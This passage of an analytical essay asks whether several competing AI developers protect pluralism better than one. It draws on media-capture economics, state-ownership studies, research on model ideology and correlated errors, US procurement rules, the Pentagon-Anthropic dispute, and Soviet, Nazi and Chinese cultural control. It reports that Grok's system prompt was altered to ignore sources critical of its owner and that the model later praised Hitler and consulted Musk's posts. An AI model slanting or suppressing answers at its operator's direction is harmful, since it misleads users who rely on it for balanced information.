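These tests also can't show what would happen with a single developer. The Chinese models come from rival companies under state direction, and there is no national monopoly to compare them with.

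Liu and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much competition helps users under a strict content law. Of the 72 political requests set in China, Doubao gave at least some help with 1, DeepSeek with 7, Kimi with 11 and Qwen with 21. A user with access only to Doubao could therefore have got help with 1 request, while a user with access to all four models could have got help with between 21 and 40, depending on how often the models helped with the same requests. Switching models would have helped many users, at least in English, but at least 32 of the requests would have got no help from any of the four Chinese models.

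## Do several competing producers protect pluralism?

Economists studied this question for newspapers and broadcasters long before chatbots existed. In some of their models, competition protects the public from a government that wants to bury bad news, while in others a monopolist may offer more variety than competing firms would. Both results can be right because the models deal with different threats.

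### The price of silence

A government that can't censor the news may still be able to pay outlets not to report it. Besley and Prat (2006) model the cost of doing so in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*. In their model, *n* news outlets all have proof that the government in office is bad. Staying in office is worth *r* to the government. An outlet that breaks the story alone earns *a* from its audience, while outlets that report it together share *a* equally. The government privately offers each outlet money to keep quiet. Because these transfers are wasteful or risky, each unit an outlet receives costs the government τ units.

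Suppose *a* is 10 and there are five outlets. If they all reported the story, each would earn 2, so a payment of 2 might seem enough to buy each one's silence. But if four outlets have sold their silence, the fifth would have the story to itself and could earn 10 by publishing it. Every outlet is in this position, so the government has to pay each of them 10. The total cost is *n*τ*a*, and capture pays only if

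*n* ≤ *r* / (τ*a*)

If *r* is 100, the costs are as follows:

| Outlets | Cost of silence if τ = 2 | Cost of silence if τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 30 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 |
| 6 | 120 | 60 |
| 10 | 200 | 100 |
| 11 | 220 | 110 |

With a transfer cost of 2, the government can afford to silence up to five outlets, and with a transfer cost of 1, up to ten, though it only breaks even at exactly five or ten. If there are more outlets than it can afford to silence, it buys none of them, because a single report would inform all the voters.

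Peru came close to testing whether competing producers protect pluralism in the 1990s, when many media outlets took bribes from Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service under President Fujimori. Montesinos kept records of his bribes, and Besley and Prat cite research showing that he paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians. He did not bribe Canal N, a small cable channel. In September 2000 it broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman, and the government fell within months.

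The transfer cost depends largely on who owns the outlets. Besley and Prat expect it to be lowest for state-owned media, unless their governance makes them independent. It should also be fairly low for an outlet whose owner has other businesses the government can help, and highest for private media with many small shareholders. Ownership could easily matter more than the number of outlets. If ministers could reward editors so easily that τ fell to 0.1, the government in the example could silence 100 outlets.

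Counting outlets can also mislead because bribes attract new ones. Suppose a bad government has a 50% chance of leaving proof behind, and running an outlet costs 2. Audiences would then support only two outlets, each expecting to earn 2.5, because a third would lower expected earnings to about 1.7 each. But if τ is 2, the government would pay up to five outlets the full 10 each, so five would open and all would keep quiet. If running an outlet cost only 0.5, audiences could support ten, which is too many for the government to buy. Low entry costs therefore protect the public better than a large number of outlets does. This is discouraging for frontier AI, which is extremely expensive to enter.

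In another version of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on reporting, and only those that spend the most uncover the hardest stories. To suppress a story, the government pays only the outlets that have uncovered it. If it can afford to pay five, voters learn the truth only when the sixth-best outlet can also uncover it. Similarly, weaker AI models that anyone can download might protect users on simple historical questions but not on questions that only the best models can answer.

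The model leaves out some things that matter for chatbots. In the model, outlets can hide news but can't invent it, whereas a chatbot can give a misleading answer. Voters in the model all learn of a story once any outlet reports it, but a chatbot's answer usually goes to one person. The model's outlets also care only about money. Besley and Prat mention an earlier version with politically motivated newspapers, in which polarisation could make capture more expensive because the government had to buy off its opponents too. But an owner who already agreed with the government might need no payment.

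### When one owner offers more variety

The economist Peter Steiner reached a less favourable view of competition in a 1952 study of radio. *A public and private-choice model of broadcasting* (Noam, 1987) places that study at the start of economists' work on programme diversity. To illustrate Steiner's argument, suppose 80% of listeners will listen only to pop music and 20% only to classical music. Three stations each want the largest possible audience.

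If the stations compete, all three play pop. Each gets a third of the pop audience, or about 27% of all listeners, which is more than the 20% it would get by switching to classical. If one company owns all three, a second pop station would only take listeners from its first, so it plays classical music on another and reaches everybody, including the minority that the competing stations don't serve.

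More competition can solve this problem. If five stations all played pop, each would get 16% of listeners, so one would switch to classical to get the 20% who prefer it. The monopolist's advantage also depends on listeners refusing their second choice. If classical fans would listen to pop when nothing else was on, the monopolist could save money by running one pop station for everybody.

A merger can also increase variety when tastes vary along a scale, such as from left to right. Suppose listeners are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and spend less time on a station the further it is from their own position. Two rivals would both move to the middle, because a station that moved left would lose listeners on its right. If each person listens for one hour minus the distance to the nearest station, the average is 45 minutes. Even without caring about pluralism, one owner of both stations would put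 them at ¼ and ¾, because that raises the average to about 52 minutes.

But a merger also makes capture cheaper. In the example of the three radio stations, silence might be worth 50 to the government and a sole report worth 10 to the station that airs it, with a transfer cost of 2. Silencing three rivals would then cost 60, so the government wouldn't try. Silencing their common owner would cost only 20, so the public would get classical music from the merger but lose the news.

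This matters for AI because a single developer could cite real variety in its products as evidence that it was harmless. Steiner's problem is also weaker for chatbots than for radio. A station plays one programme at a time, while a chatbot can explain a tax cut to a socialist and a libertarian at once, in terms each finds agreeable. Any competitor can do this too, so a monopoly offers less of an advantage. Default answers may still drift towards the middle, and most people probably never ask for anything else.

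### Newspapers and television in 97 countries

*Who Owns the Media?* (Djankov, McLiesh and colleagues, 2003) is the best-known comparison of state and private media. It traces who ultimately controlled the five largest daily newspapers and television stations in each of 97 countries at the end of 1999. On average, the state controlled 29% of the newspapers and 60% of the stations. It had a monopoly, defined as more than 75% of the market, over newspapers in 21 countries and over television in 43.

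Djankov and colleagues then compared countries while holding constant income, school enrolment, autocracy and state ownership of other industries. State ownership of the entire press, compared with none of it, was associated with scores 0.18 lower for political rights and 0.15 lower for civil liberties, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Property was also less secure and corruption somewhat higher where the state owned the press. For television, most of the political and economic results were too weak to distinguish from chance. They suggest that private newspapers may keep state broadcasters honest, and they found worse outcomes where the state owned both newspapers and television.

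The study does not claim to show that state ownership caused these problems. A government that wants to control information may buy newspapers and restrict other freedoms for the same reason. Full state ownership of the press was also associated with a life expectancy almost ten years lower. Bad newspapers may well let a government neglect its hospitals, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the comparison probably also reflects other differences between the countries.

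Another objection is that the study's "state-owned" category covers institutions as different as the BBC and a television station run directly by Myanmar's military. *Auntie knows best?*, by Soroka, Andrew and colleagues, compared people in several countries and found that public broadcasters improved knowledge of hard news more than commercial news did. The size of the improvement varied with the broadcasters' legal independence, share of public funding and audience size. This doesn't contradict the result for newspapers, but it suggests that averaging all state-owned media together hides the cases a designer of a public AI laboratory would most want to copy.

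The categories can also make the state look weaker than it is. Singapore's five leading newspapers counted as family-owned, although the government had to approve the holders of shares carrying 200 votes each. Ukraine shows why informal ties matter. During the first round of an election there, international monitors measured how much coverage each television channel gave the incumbent president, and how much of that coverage was favourable:

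| Channel | Ownership | Coverage given to the incumbent | Favourable share of that coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UT1 | State | 51% | 75% |
| Inter | Private, with a senior parliamentary official as part-owner | 48.5% | 73% |
| 1+1 | Private majority, with a non-voting state stake | 34% | 50% |
| STB | Private | 23% | 40% |

Inter was nominally private but behaved almost exactly like the state channel. The comparison covers only four channels, but their ranking matches what Besley and Prat would predict from the cost of rewarding each owner.

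The most important question about a single AI developer is whether the damage comes from state ownership or from monopoly. Djankov and colleagues tried to answer this for the press by grouping countries according to how much of it the state owned. If only monopoly mattered, partial state ownership should have done no harm. They found slightly better outcomes where the state owned least than in the middle groups, which suggests monopoly isn't the only cause, but they call the evidence very weak. Almost every press monopoly in their data belonged to a state, so they couldn't test the effect of a private one.

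Besley and Prat report a cruder comparison of 88 countries, based largely on the same ownership data. Heads of government had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state owned much of the press and 5.2 years elsewhere. They had averaged 10.8 years where five outlets held more than three-quarters of the newspaper market and 5.3 years elsewhere. These figures fit the theory, but they aren't adjusted for other differences between countries, and many dictatorships have a press that is both state-owned and concentrated.

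### Do rival AI models have different outlooks?

The evidence on whether rival AI models really differ is mixed. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked models from several countries to describe thousands of political figures, then to rate how positive their own descriptions were. Asking for descriptions first was sensible because a model that won't give an opinion of a politician when asked directly may still describe him favorably or unfavorably. Western and non-Western models differed in how favorably they described the figures, and the differences tended to match where the models came from. American models also differed from one another, particularly over figures associated with inclusion and inequality.

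This is encouraging for pluralism, though it doesn't show that anyone chose the differences. Different average ratings also don't mean that users can find every serious view in at least one model, because five models could rank politicians differently and all leave out the same argument.

Other research finds much more similarity. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users, each with many possible good answers, and studied more than 70 models. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver." The companies that made these models compete fiercely, but a user who switched between them would mostly have got the river metaphor again.

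The result is worrying even though dull metaphors do no political harm. The same causes, such as similar post-training methods and training on the same web pages, could also narrow what models say about politics. The study doesn't show that they do, and companies may take more care over how their models discuss abortion than over the metaphors they use.

Shared mistakes are more serious, because people often check one chatbot's answer by asking another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made especially similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models from different companies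 also shared many errors.

A rough calculation shows how much this could weaken a second opinion. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors were independent and spread randomly over three wrong answers, both would give the same wrong answer to 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or 1.3%, of questions. But suppose the second model gets half of the first model's missed questions wrong too, and gives the same wrong answer to 60% of those. The figure rises to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 6%, so agreement between the models would mislead the user more than four times as often.

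Some of the agreement may be due to bad questions. If an answer key is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the correct answer. Still, the models' errors don't look independent. The models seem to differ most where their developers deliberately made different choices, and least where they all relied on the same text and methods.

### A private owner changes his model

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-documented case of a developer repeatedly changing a model's politics. In February 2025, users found that its system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The company said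 that somebody had changed the prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. It then started publishing Grok's system prompts.

That July, xAI added an instruction to Grok's prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, the social network that Musk also owns. xAI apologised and blamed a code change that had exposed Grok to extremist posts by users. Soon after, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and immigration, and xAI changed the prompt again.

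Musk corrected Grok unusually directly in July 2025, after it named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. He called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day Grok named low fertility instead. The New York Times, which described this in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), also put 41 political questions to different versions of Grok. From May to July, the answers moved to the right on more than half of the questions but to the left on some social ones, so Musk either didn't want complete control over the answers or didn't have it.

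Competition did not prevent any of this, but it limited the damage, because nobody had to use Grok and other developers didn't copy the changes. If there had been only one developer, an owner or minister like Musk could have changed the answer for everybody overnight.

Outsiders may not always notice when a developer changes how a model answers. The most notorious changes to Grok were easy to notice because they were clumsy and Grok posts many of its answers publicly on X. A developer who wanted a small shift on taxation and tested the new prompt properly first could probably make one without causing a scandal.

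Several biased developers may also be a poor substitute for a few fair ones. Besley and Prat acknowledge research in which more outlets lead to more bias, either because readers like having their beliefs confirmed or because reporters have opinions of their own. Chatbots might divide in the same way, with conservatives using one and progressives another, so that people seldom meet differing views even though they have access to them. This is a real drawback of competition, but users who become curious can still switch to another chatbot.

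### Neutrality as a condition of sale

A government can pressure several developers at once by attaching conditions to what it buys. The White House's *Executive Order 14319* (2025), titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and neutral. Models must be truthful about uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

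The order's stated aim is neutrality, and some of its complaints were fair. It mentions an AI model, evidently Google's Gemini, that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures. Google had paused the feature in February 2024, long before the order. The order also says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private marketplace. Its rules apply only to what agencies buy, whereas China's content rules apply to chatbots offered to the public.

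Read literally, the order also lets developers keep a slant if they disclose it. It forbids them to intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless a user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. A company can comply by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Allowing disclosed slants should help pluralism because buyers can then choose between known positions.

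The order doesn't describe ideology neutrally. All three of its examples are of models leaning left, and it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it objects to. Social scientists argue about how to measure both, and a truthful model would sometimes need to discuss the evidence for them. A company that isn't sure what an official would call dogma may make its model avoid the subject. The financial risk also falls mostly on the supplier, which has to pay the cost of removing its model if it loses its contract for breaking the rules.

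*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget director's memorandum on carrying out the order, is more even-handed than the order itself. It repeats the neutrality principle but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask suppliers for their acceptable use policy, documents summarising how the model works, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They can also ask about training, system prompts, filters, tests for bias and whether the company changed the model to satisfy a foreign government. The memorandum tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. It gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their policies and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

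Both documents give less detail about models that the government builds itself. The order calls for guidance on whether the principles should apply to them. Vought leaves that decision to each agency, though he expects an agency building a model to document its training and testing. If the only frontier developer were a federal laboratory, its own managers could therefore decide whether its models were neutral. National security systems are exempt, and a secret AGI project would probably count as one.

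The order's effect on commercial models is hard to judge because the companies were already moving in the same direction. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and that Llama 4 refused far fewer questions on debated political topics. In October, OpenAI published a test of about 500 politically loaded prompts and estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT answers showed any political bias. In November, Anthropic published a test using 1,350 pairs of prompts, with each pair requesting similar help from opposing political perspectives. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed 94% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

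Tests like these are useful, and the memorandum lists paired political prompts as something agencies may ask about. But a company that designs and grades its own test has a conflict of interest, and checking whether a model helps even-handedly with essays reveals little about which facts it leaves out.

Neutrality can also conflict with pluralism. If every developer trained its model to pass the same neutrality test, each model might become fairer but also more like the others, and whoever wrote the test would influence all of them. This would be a small drawback if the test only removed crude propaganda, but a larger one if it came to define which disagreements were respectable.

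Such influence would be easy to look for in chatbots' vocabulary. The Trump administration has used "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in the names of its accord with the AI companies, its coordinating force and a Justice Department task force. If several companies' chatbots began using the official phrase when their users hadn't, testers could date the change for each model. The change alone wouldn't prove that officials had asked for it, because models also pick up new words from the press.

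### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows what can happen when a company refuses a government's terms. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later demanded the right to use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon announced that it would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

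xAI had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order and said it contained similar limits on surveillance and weapons. It tightened the wording a few days later after criticism. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

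Although the dispute didn't concern the model's answers to the public, it is useful evidence about pressure on several firms. One firm, Anthropic, refused, as one would hope with several developers, and made the quarrel public. It also gained customers. Claude topped Apple's American chart of free apps that weekend, which resembles the extra audience that Besley and Prat expect for an outlet that refuses to go along with the others. Anthropic could afford to refuse partly because most of its revenue came from elsewhere.

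Besley and Prat also consider a government that rewards outlets with favours instead of cash, such as exclusive interviews. A favour is worth less to each outlet when more of them receive it, so capture is again harder when there are more outlets. Suppose obedient AI companies share government contracts worth 40, and the only company to refuse would gain 10 from the public. With three companies, each company's share is about 13, so they all obey. With five, each share is 8, so a company gains more by refusing.

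The model doesn't cover threats, which work differently. The government has to pay every outlet that accepts a bribe, but a threat that succeeds costs it almost nothing, so it can threaten ten companies nearly as cheaply as one. Competition may even make the threat more believable. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because OpenAI and xAI were willing to replace it. A private company would have been much better able to refuse if it had been the military's only possible supplier.

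That limits what we can expect from competition, but it doesn't support a state-directed monopoly. A national laboratory would have no public customers to fall back on if the government cut its budget, and its director could lose his job for refusing its demands. A private monopoly wouldn't be safe for long either, because a government that depended on one company would have a strong motive to take it over. With several companies, officials could punish Anthropic but couldn't stop the public from using Claude.

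## What happened when states took control of art, literature and science?

In the twentieth century, several governments had much more power over writers and scientists than Washington has over AI companies. The Soviet Union used that power longest. Since its archives began to open around 1990, historians have learned a lot about how its controls worked and where they failed.

### One union for every writer

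Soviet writers in the 1920s belonged to rival groups. The fiercest was the Russian Association of Proletarian Writers (RAPP), whose leaders used their journals to attack fellow communists as well as writers outside the party. On 23 April 1932 the party's Central Committee dissolved RAPP and ordered all writers who supported Soviet power to join a single union with a communist faction inside it. The Central Committee complained in its decree that the existing organisations had become "too narrow" (*On Restructuring Literary-Artistic Organizations*, 1932, in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History).

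Many writers had good reason to welcome this. RAPP had persecuted authors who supported the Soviet state, and the new union was more inclusive, according to the encyclopedia article *Russian Association of Proletarian Writers*. But RAPP had claimed some autonomy from the Central Committee, whereas the union accepted that it was subordinate to the party. *Guiding Soviet Writers* (Any, 2025) describes how Stalin publicly scolded RAPP's leaders for alienating writers outside the party. Two years later he put the union under Aleksandr Shcherbakov, an official with no literary background.

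At its first congress in 1934, the union adopted socialist realism as the method of Soviet literature. Russian Life (2009) quotes the official definition, which asked for a faithful picture of reality "in its revolutionary development". The last phrase gave officials wide discretion. Even if a novelist described hungry peasants accurately, officials could fault him for leaving out the prosperous future that was supposedly coming. *Howling in Unison*, Morson's review of Any's history of the union, recounts that when Vasily Grossman defended one of his novels as truthful, Maxim Gorky, the most famous Soviet writer, replied that Marxism revealed a higher truth than the facts in front of Grossman.

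Russian Life also retells a Soviet joke about a painter who earns a rich reward for painting a sultan on horseback, in profile. In the usual version the sultan has only one eye, and the profile hides this without showing anything false.

von Geldern, in *Socialist Realism*, thinks the style was as suitable as any other for expressing a vision of socialist society. What made it unusual was that the state had no other official method.

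### Homes, pay and paper

Stalin relied on rewards as well as orders. In the bargain Any describes, writers got better housing and food, working holidays and high status, and were expected to glorify the state in return. According to *Writers' Congress*, an essay in the Seventeen Moments archive, the writers' union controlled which publisher issued which book and handed out country houses, and nobody published non-members. *The Phenomenon of Collective Estate in Peredelkino. 1936‒1938* (Koznova, 2023) studies the early years of an exclusive writers' village near Moscow. From 1934 the union also oversaw the office that collected authors' royalties (*Documents from the Russian State Archive of Literature and Art (RGALI)*). A writer who offended the union could therefore lose his publisher, his income and his home.

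A writer could also lose his life. Morson says the union began with 2,200 members, and by Stalin's death in 1953 the authorities had arrested 2,000 writers, three-quarters of whom were executed or died in labour camps. These figures don't give a death rate, because new members kept joining, but most writers must have known colleagues who had disappeared.

Publishers could promote a book or limit its reach by deciding how many copies to print. Mizernaia (2025), in *“Formative Censorship” within “Sovetskii Pisatel’” Publishing House (1934-1940)*, used the archives of Sovetskii Pisatel’ ("Soviet Writer"), a leading fiction publisher. Its 1937 plan set the largest print runs, 30,000 copies each, for books on safe subjects, such as *Lenin and Stalin in Fiction*, and books by trusted authors, such as Aleksey Tolstoy. Paper was very scarce, so a long run for one book left less paper for others.

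### How a manuscript became a book

Glavlit, the state censorship office, had to approve almost everything before it appeared. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Last Published Statute on Censorship* (1931) sets out its powers. It could ban works that contained propaganda against Soviet power, revealed state secrets, aroused nationalist or religious fanaticism, or were pornographic. Its representatives worked inside publishing houses and radio stations, which had to pay for them. At the main group of state publishers, the managers themselves acted as Glavlit's representatives. Printers had to hand over five copies of every work before publication.

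Publications of the Central Committee and the Academy of Sciences were exempt from the political checks, but Glavlit still read them for secrets. Glavlit's first regulations, issued in 1922, had contained similar exemptions, according to *The history of Soviet censorship, June ’70 (14.9)* (2014), from the underground journal *A Chronicle of Current Events*.

A publisher's staff had usually made a manuscript acceptable to the censors before it reached Glavlit. Mizernaia calls this "formative censorship" because the staff wanted to print books and changed them until they could. As many as seven reviewers might read one manuscript, and they often disagreed about both its quality and its politics.

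In 1940, for example, two reviewers read a collection of short comic folk songs. One wanted to cut verses about laziness, political opposition and women who loved several men, and asked why there were none about heroes such as Marshal Voroshilov. The other, the poet and senior literary official Alexei Surkov, complained that hacks on regional newspapers had written many of the supposed folk songs, but he accepted the additions for the sake of "balance". The book came out in 1941 without the offending verses and with four about Voroshilov, probably written for the purpose.

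The Soviet party leadership controlled writing on some subjects. In 1938 it condemned Lenin's widow, Nadezhda Krupskaya, for helping with a novel about him without the Central Committee's knowledge. It accused her of turning a matter for the whole party into a family affair, according to the resolution in ibiblio's *Marietta Shaginian's Novel*.

Publishers had no complete list of what they could print, and a book that was acceptable one year could ruin them later. Mizernaia found that one director of the publisher Sovetskii Pisatel' lost his job in 1948 partly because he had published Anna Akhmatova's poems in 1940. An earlier director had asked editors to promise in writing that nothing would happen to their authors in the near future. Editors protected themselves by choosing dull books that nobody could object to, known in the trade as grey literature. Officials then complained about these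 books, because publishers had to sell enough copies to avoid a loss.

Glavlit could also withdraw a book it had approved. Golovskoy (1985), in *Is There Censorship in the Soviet Union?*, reproduces an order from November 1979 to remove six books by A. L. L'vov, who had emigrated several years before, from libraries and bookshops. The books had appeared legally between 1966 and 1972, with a combined print run of 155,000 copies. Librarians had to retrieve copies from borrowers, but restricted libraries kept theirs, and many copies in private homes presumably survived.

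### The refusal of *Doctor Zhivago*

Boris Pasternak's *Doctor Zhivago*, a novel about a doctor and poet in the Russian Revolution, shows how the Soviet state refused a book after Stalin's death, when controls were looser. Peter Finn and Petra Couvée tell the story in *The Zhivago Affair* (2014), using Soviet and CIA documents. Early in 1956 Pasternak submitted the novel to *Novy Mir*, a leading literary magazine. In May he also gave a copy to an Italian communist working in Moscow, who took it to the Milan publisher Giangiacomo Feltrinelli.

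In September, five members of *Novy Mir*'s editorial board sent Pasternak a long rejection letter. They said that the spirit of the novel was a refusal to accept the socialist revolution, and that cuts and revisions, the usual way to make a book safe, could not change this. Glavlit therefore apparently never had to decide. But the board was not fully independent, because Central Committee officials had already condemned the manuscript in August.

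In January 1957, despite the refusal, a state publisher, Goslitizdat, signed a contract for an edited version. Feltrinelli agreed to wait until September, but no Soviet edition appeared. Under official pressure, Pasternak sent telegrams asking for his manuscript back, but he had already told Feltrinelli to trust only messages in French. In October Surkov, who now ran the Writers' Union, went to Milan to argue in person and also failed. Feltrinelli published the novel in Italian in November. The CIA then arranged a Russian edition, and its partners gave copies to Soviet visitors at the 1958 World's Fair in Brussels.

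On 23 October 1958 Pasternak won the Nobel Prize in Literature. The Writers' Union expelled him four days later, and on 29 October he declined the prize. About 800 Moscow writers then met, endorsed the expulsion and asked the government to take away his citizenship, though few of them can have read *Doctor Zhivago*. He lost much of his translation work but kept his house in Peredelkino, and he died in 1960. *Novy Mir* published the novel in 1988.

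Soviet controls kept Pasternak's *Doctor Zhivago* from most readers in the country for thirty years, but the attempt to suppress the novel helped make it famous abroad. Pasternak needed only one publisher the Soviet party couldn't command, and the one he found was himself a communist.

### Compulsory membership in Germany

The Nazi government directed the arts without taking over most of the producers. In September 1933 it created the Reich Chamber of Culture under the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, with separate chambers for literature, the press, radio, theatre, music, film and the visual arts. Anyone who wanted to work in these fields had to belong, and officials could reject or expel people they considered unreliable or unsuitable. They used this power to remove most Jewish members, largely from 1935 onward. Political loyalty did not always protect artists. The painter Emil Nolde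 supported the Nazis, but the chamber expelled him in 1941 and banned him from working professionally.

The historian Alan Steinweis shows in *Art, Ideology, and Economics in Nazi Germany* (1993) that many artists had wanted something like the chambers long before 1933. They hoped for pensions, professional standing and protection from amateur competitors. The chambers provided some of this, which made political exclusion look more like ordinary professional regulation.

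Most publishers remained private, and before the war most books needed no approval before printing. The authorities could ban a book afterwards, when the publisher had already paid for it, so publishers had a strong reason to censor themselves. The state made many competing firms obey by controlling who could work in the trade.

### Eight model works in China

China's Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, permitted even fewer works. Mao Zedong's wife, Jiang Qing, oversaw the creation of model works for other performers to copy. By 1967 the official list had eight: five Peking operas, two ballets and a symphony based on one of the operas. Older plays and most films disappeared from public view, and for several years the studios made no ordinary feature films.

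The model works followed a rule called the three prominences. Positive characters had to stand out from the other characters, heroes from the positive characters, and the main hero from the other heroes. People joked that 800 million Chinese were watching eight shows, though officials later added more works to the list.

Historians have qualified this picture. Paul Clark's *The Chinese Cultural Revolution* (2008) takes the model works seriously as innovations in music and staging. For *A Continuous Revolution* (2012), Barbara Mittler interviewed people who had lived through the period. Some remembered the works with pleasure and had also read forbidden books at home. The state had cut the public repertoire to almost nothing, but people still wanted other things. Zhang Yang's novel *The Second Handshake* circulated in handwritten copies. The police arrested him for it in 1975, but it sold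 millions of copies after its legal publication in 1979.

### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

When a state directs a science, people may also go on believing false things. Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, became famous around 1930 for chilling and moistening seeds so that farmers could sow winter crops in spring. He claimed that plants could pass on traits they acquired from their surroundings, and denied that genes were the basis of heredity. Officials badly wanted larger harvests after the disasters of collectivisation, and Lysenko promised quick results, while geneticists could offer only years of careful breeding. The police arrested the country's leading plant geneticist, Nikolai Vavilov, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943.

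Other geneticists kept working and criticising Lysenko. Nikolai Krementsov's *Stalinist Science* (1997), which draws on party and academy archives, shows that they were gaining influence after the war. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, who ran the Central Committee's science section, criticised Lysenko in a lecture. Lysenko complained to Stalin, who sided with him. That August, at a meeting of the agricultural academy, Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had examined and approved his report. Officials then dismissed geneticists, closed laboratories and rewrote courses and textbooks.

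Stalin had edited the report himself. The historian Kirill Rossianov compared the drafts and found that Stalin had removed much of the language about "bourgeois" biology. Next to a claim that all science depends on class, Stalin had written "Ha-ha-ha" and asked about mathematics. So Marxist doctrine does not fully explain the episode. David Joravsky argued in *The Lysenko Affair* (1970) that the impatience of officials facing a farming crisis mattered more than ideology, and Stalin's edits fit that reasonably well.

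The damage is hard to measure. Collectivisation and grain seizures caused the famine of 1932–33, for which people sometimes blame Lysenko. The losses after 1948 are clearer. Students learned false biology, and researchers fell behind just as molecular genetics was beginning elsewhere. Lysenko opposed breeding maize hybrids from inbred plants, a method that was greatly increasing American farmers' yields, and the Soviet Union adopted these hybrids on a large scale only in the mid-1950s. Khrushchev also supported Lysenko, whose influence collapsed only after Khrushchev's fall in 1964.

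The Soviet Union had several institutes with rival views on heredity. Some of their scientists exposed Lysenko's mistakes, but this wasn't enough, because one man could overrule all of them and a few ministries controlled their jobs.

### Why did physics escape?

Officials planned a similar physics meeting for March 1949, where speakers would condemn "idealism" in relativity and quantum mechanics, but cancelled it shortly before it was due to open. The usual explanation is that Stalin needed the atomic bomb. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) recounts a story in which Igor Kurchatov, the bomb project's scientific head, told Lavrenty Beria, the minister in charge, that rejecting these theories would mean giving up the bomb. Stalin supposedly agreed to leave the physicists in peace, adding that "we can always shoot them later".

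The timing fits, since the first Soviet bomb test came five months after the cancellation, but the story depends on later recollections. Alexei Kojevnikov, in *Stalin's Great Science* (2004), is sceptical and gives more weight to a quarrel between university physicists and those in the Academy of Sciences. A state's need for a science can't be the whole explanation anyway, because Stalin needed grain at least as much as he needed a bomb. Other fields varied too:

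| Field | What the state wanted from it | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Genetics | Better harvests | Suppressed teaching and most research after August 1948 |
| Physics | The bomb | Planned a hostile meeting, then cancelled it in 1949 |
| Chemistry | Industrial materials | Condemned one theory of chemical bonding in 1951 but left most research alone |
| Cybernetics | Air defence and automation | Allowed attacks in the press in the early 1950s while engineers built computers |

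How quickly a mistake would show may matter more than how useful a science is. Leaders learn at once that a bomb built on false physics doesn't explode, but a farming method can fail for years while its inventor blames the weather. Lysenko got much of his evidence from questionnaires that farm managers had strong reasons to answer favourably. He also offered Stalin an alternative to genetics, whereas no critic of quantum mechanics could offer another way to build a bomb.

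In Germany in 1937, Nazi opponents of modern physics attacked Werner Heisenberg for teaching Einstein's theories. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, cleared him in July 1938, several months before the discovery of nuclear fission, so the prospect of a bomb can't have been the reason. A connection between their families helped, as did support from a leading aerodynamics expert. This case involves only one physicist in another country, but it suggests that patrons can sometimes protect a science before it has an obvious military use.

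Soviet physicists didn't entirely escape repression. The police shot the theorist Matvei Bronstein in 1938 and held Lev Landau, a future Nobel laureate, for a year. But physicists' standing later allowed them to help other scientists, and in 1958 Kurchatov's atomic institute opened a radiobiology department where geneticists could work while Lysenko still had power.

### Where control had gaps

Even under Stalin, people found ways around the system. Any describes the children's editor Samuil Marshak, who taught his staff in Leningrad to look for originality and help writers develop it. In the mid-1930s Moscow editors rejected a story by Ian Larri about two children and a professor who shrink and have to survive among insects. They said the story made nature a threat, when children should learn that humans master it. Marshak overruled them, and the book, published in 1937, is still in print.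 He may have had this freedom partly because officials took children's books less seriously, but the police still arrested several writers who worked for his magazines.

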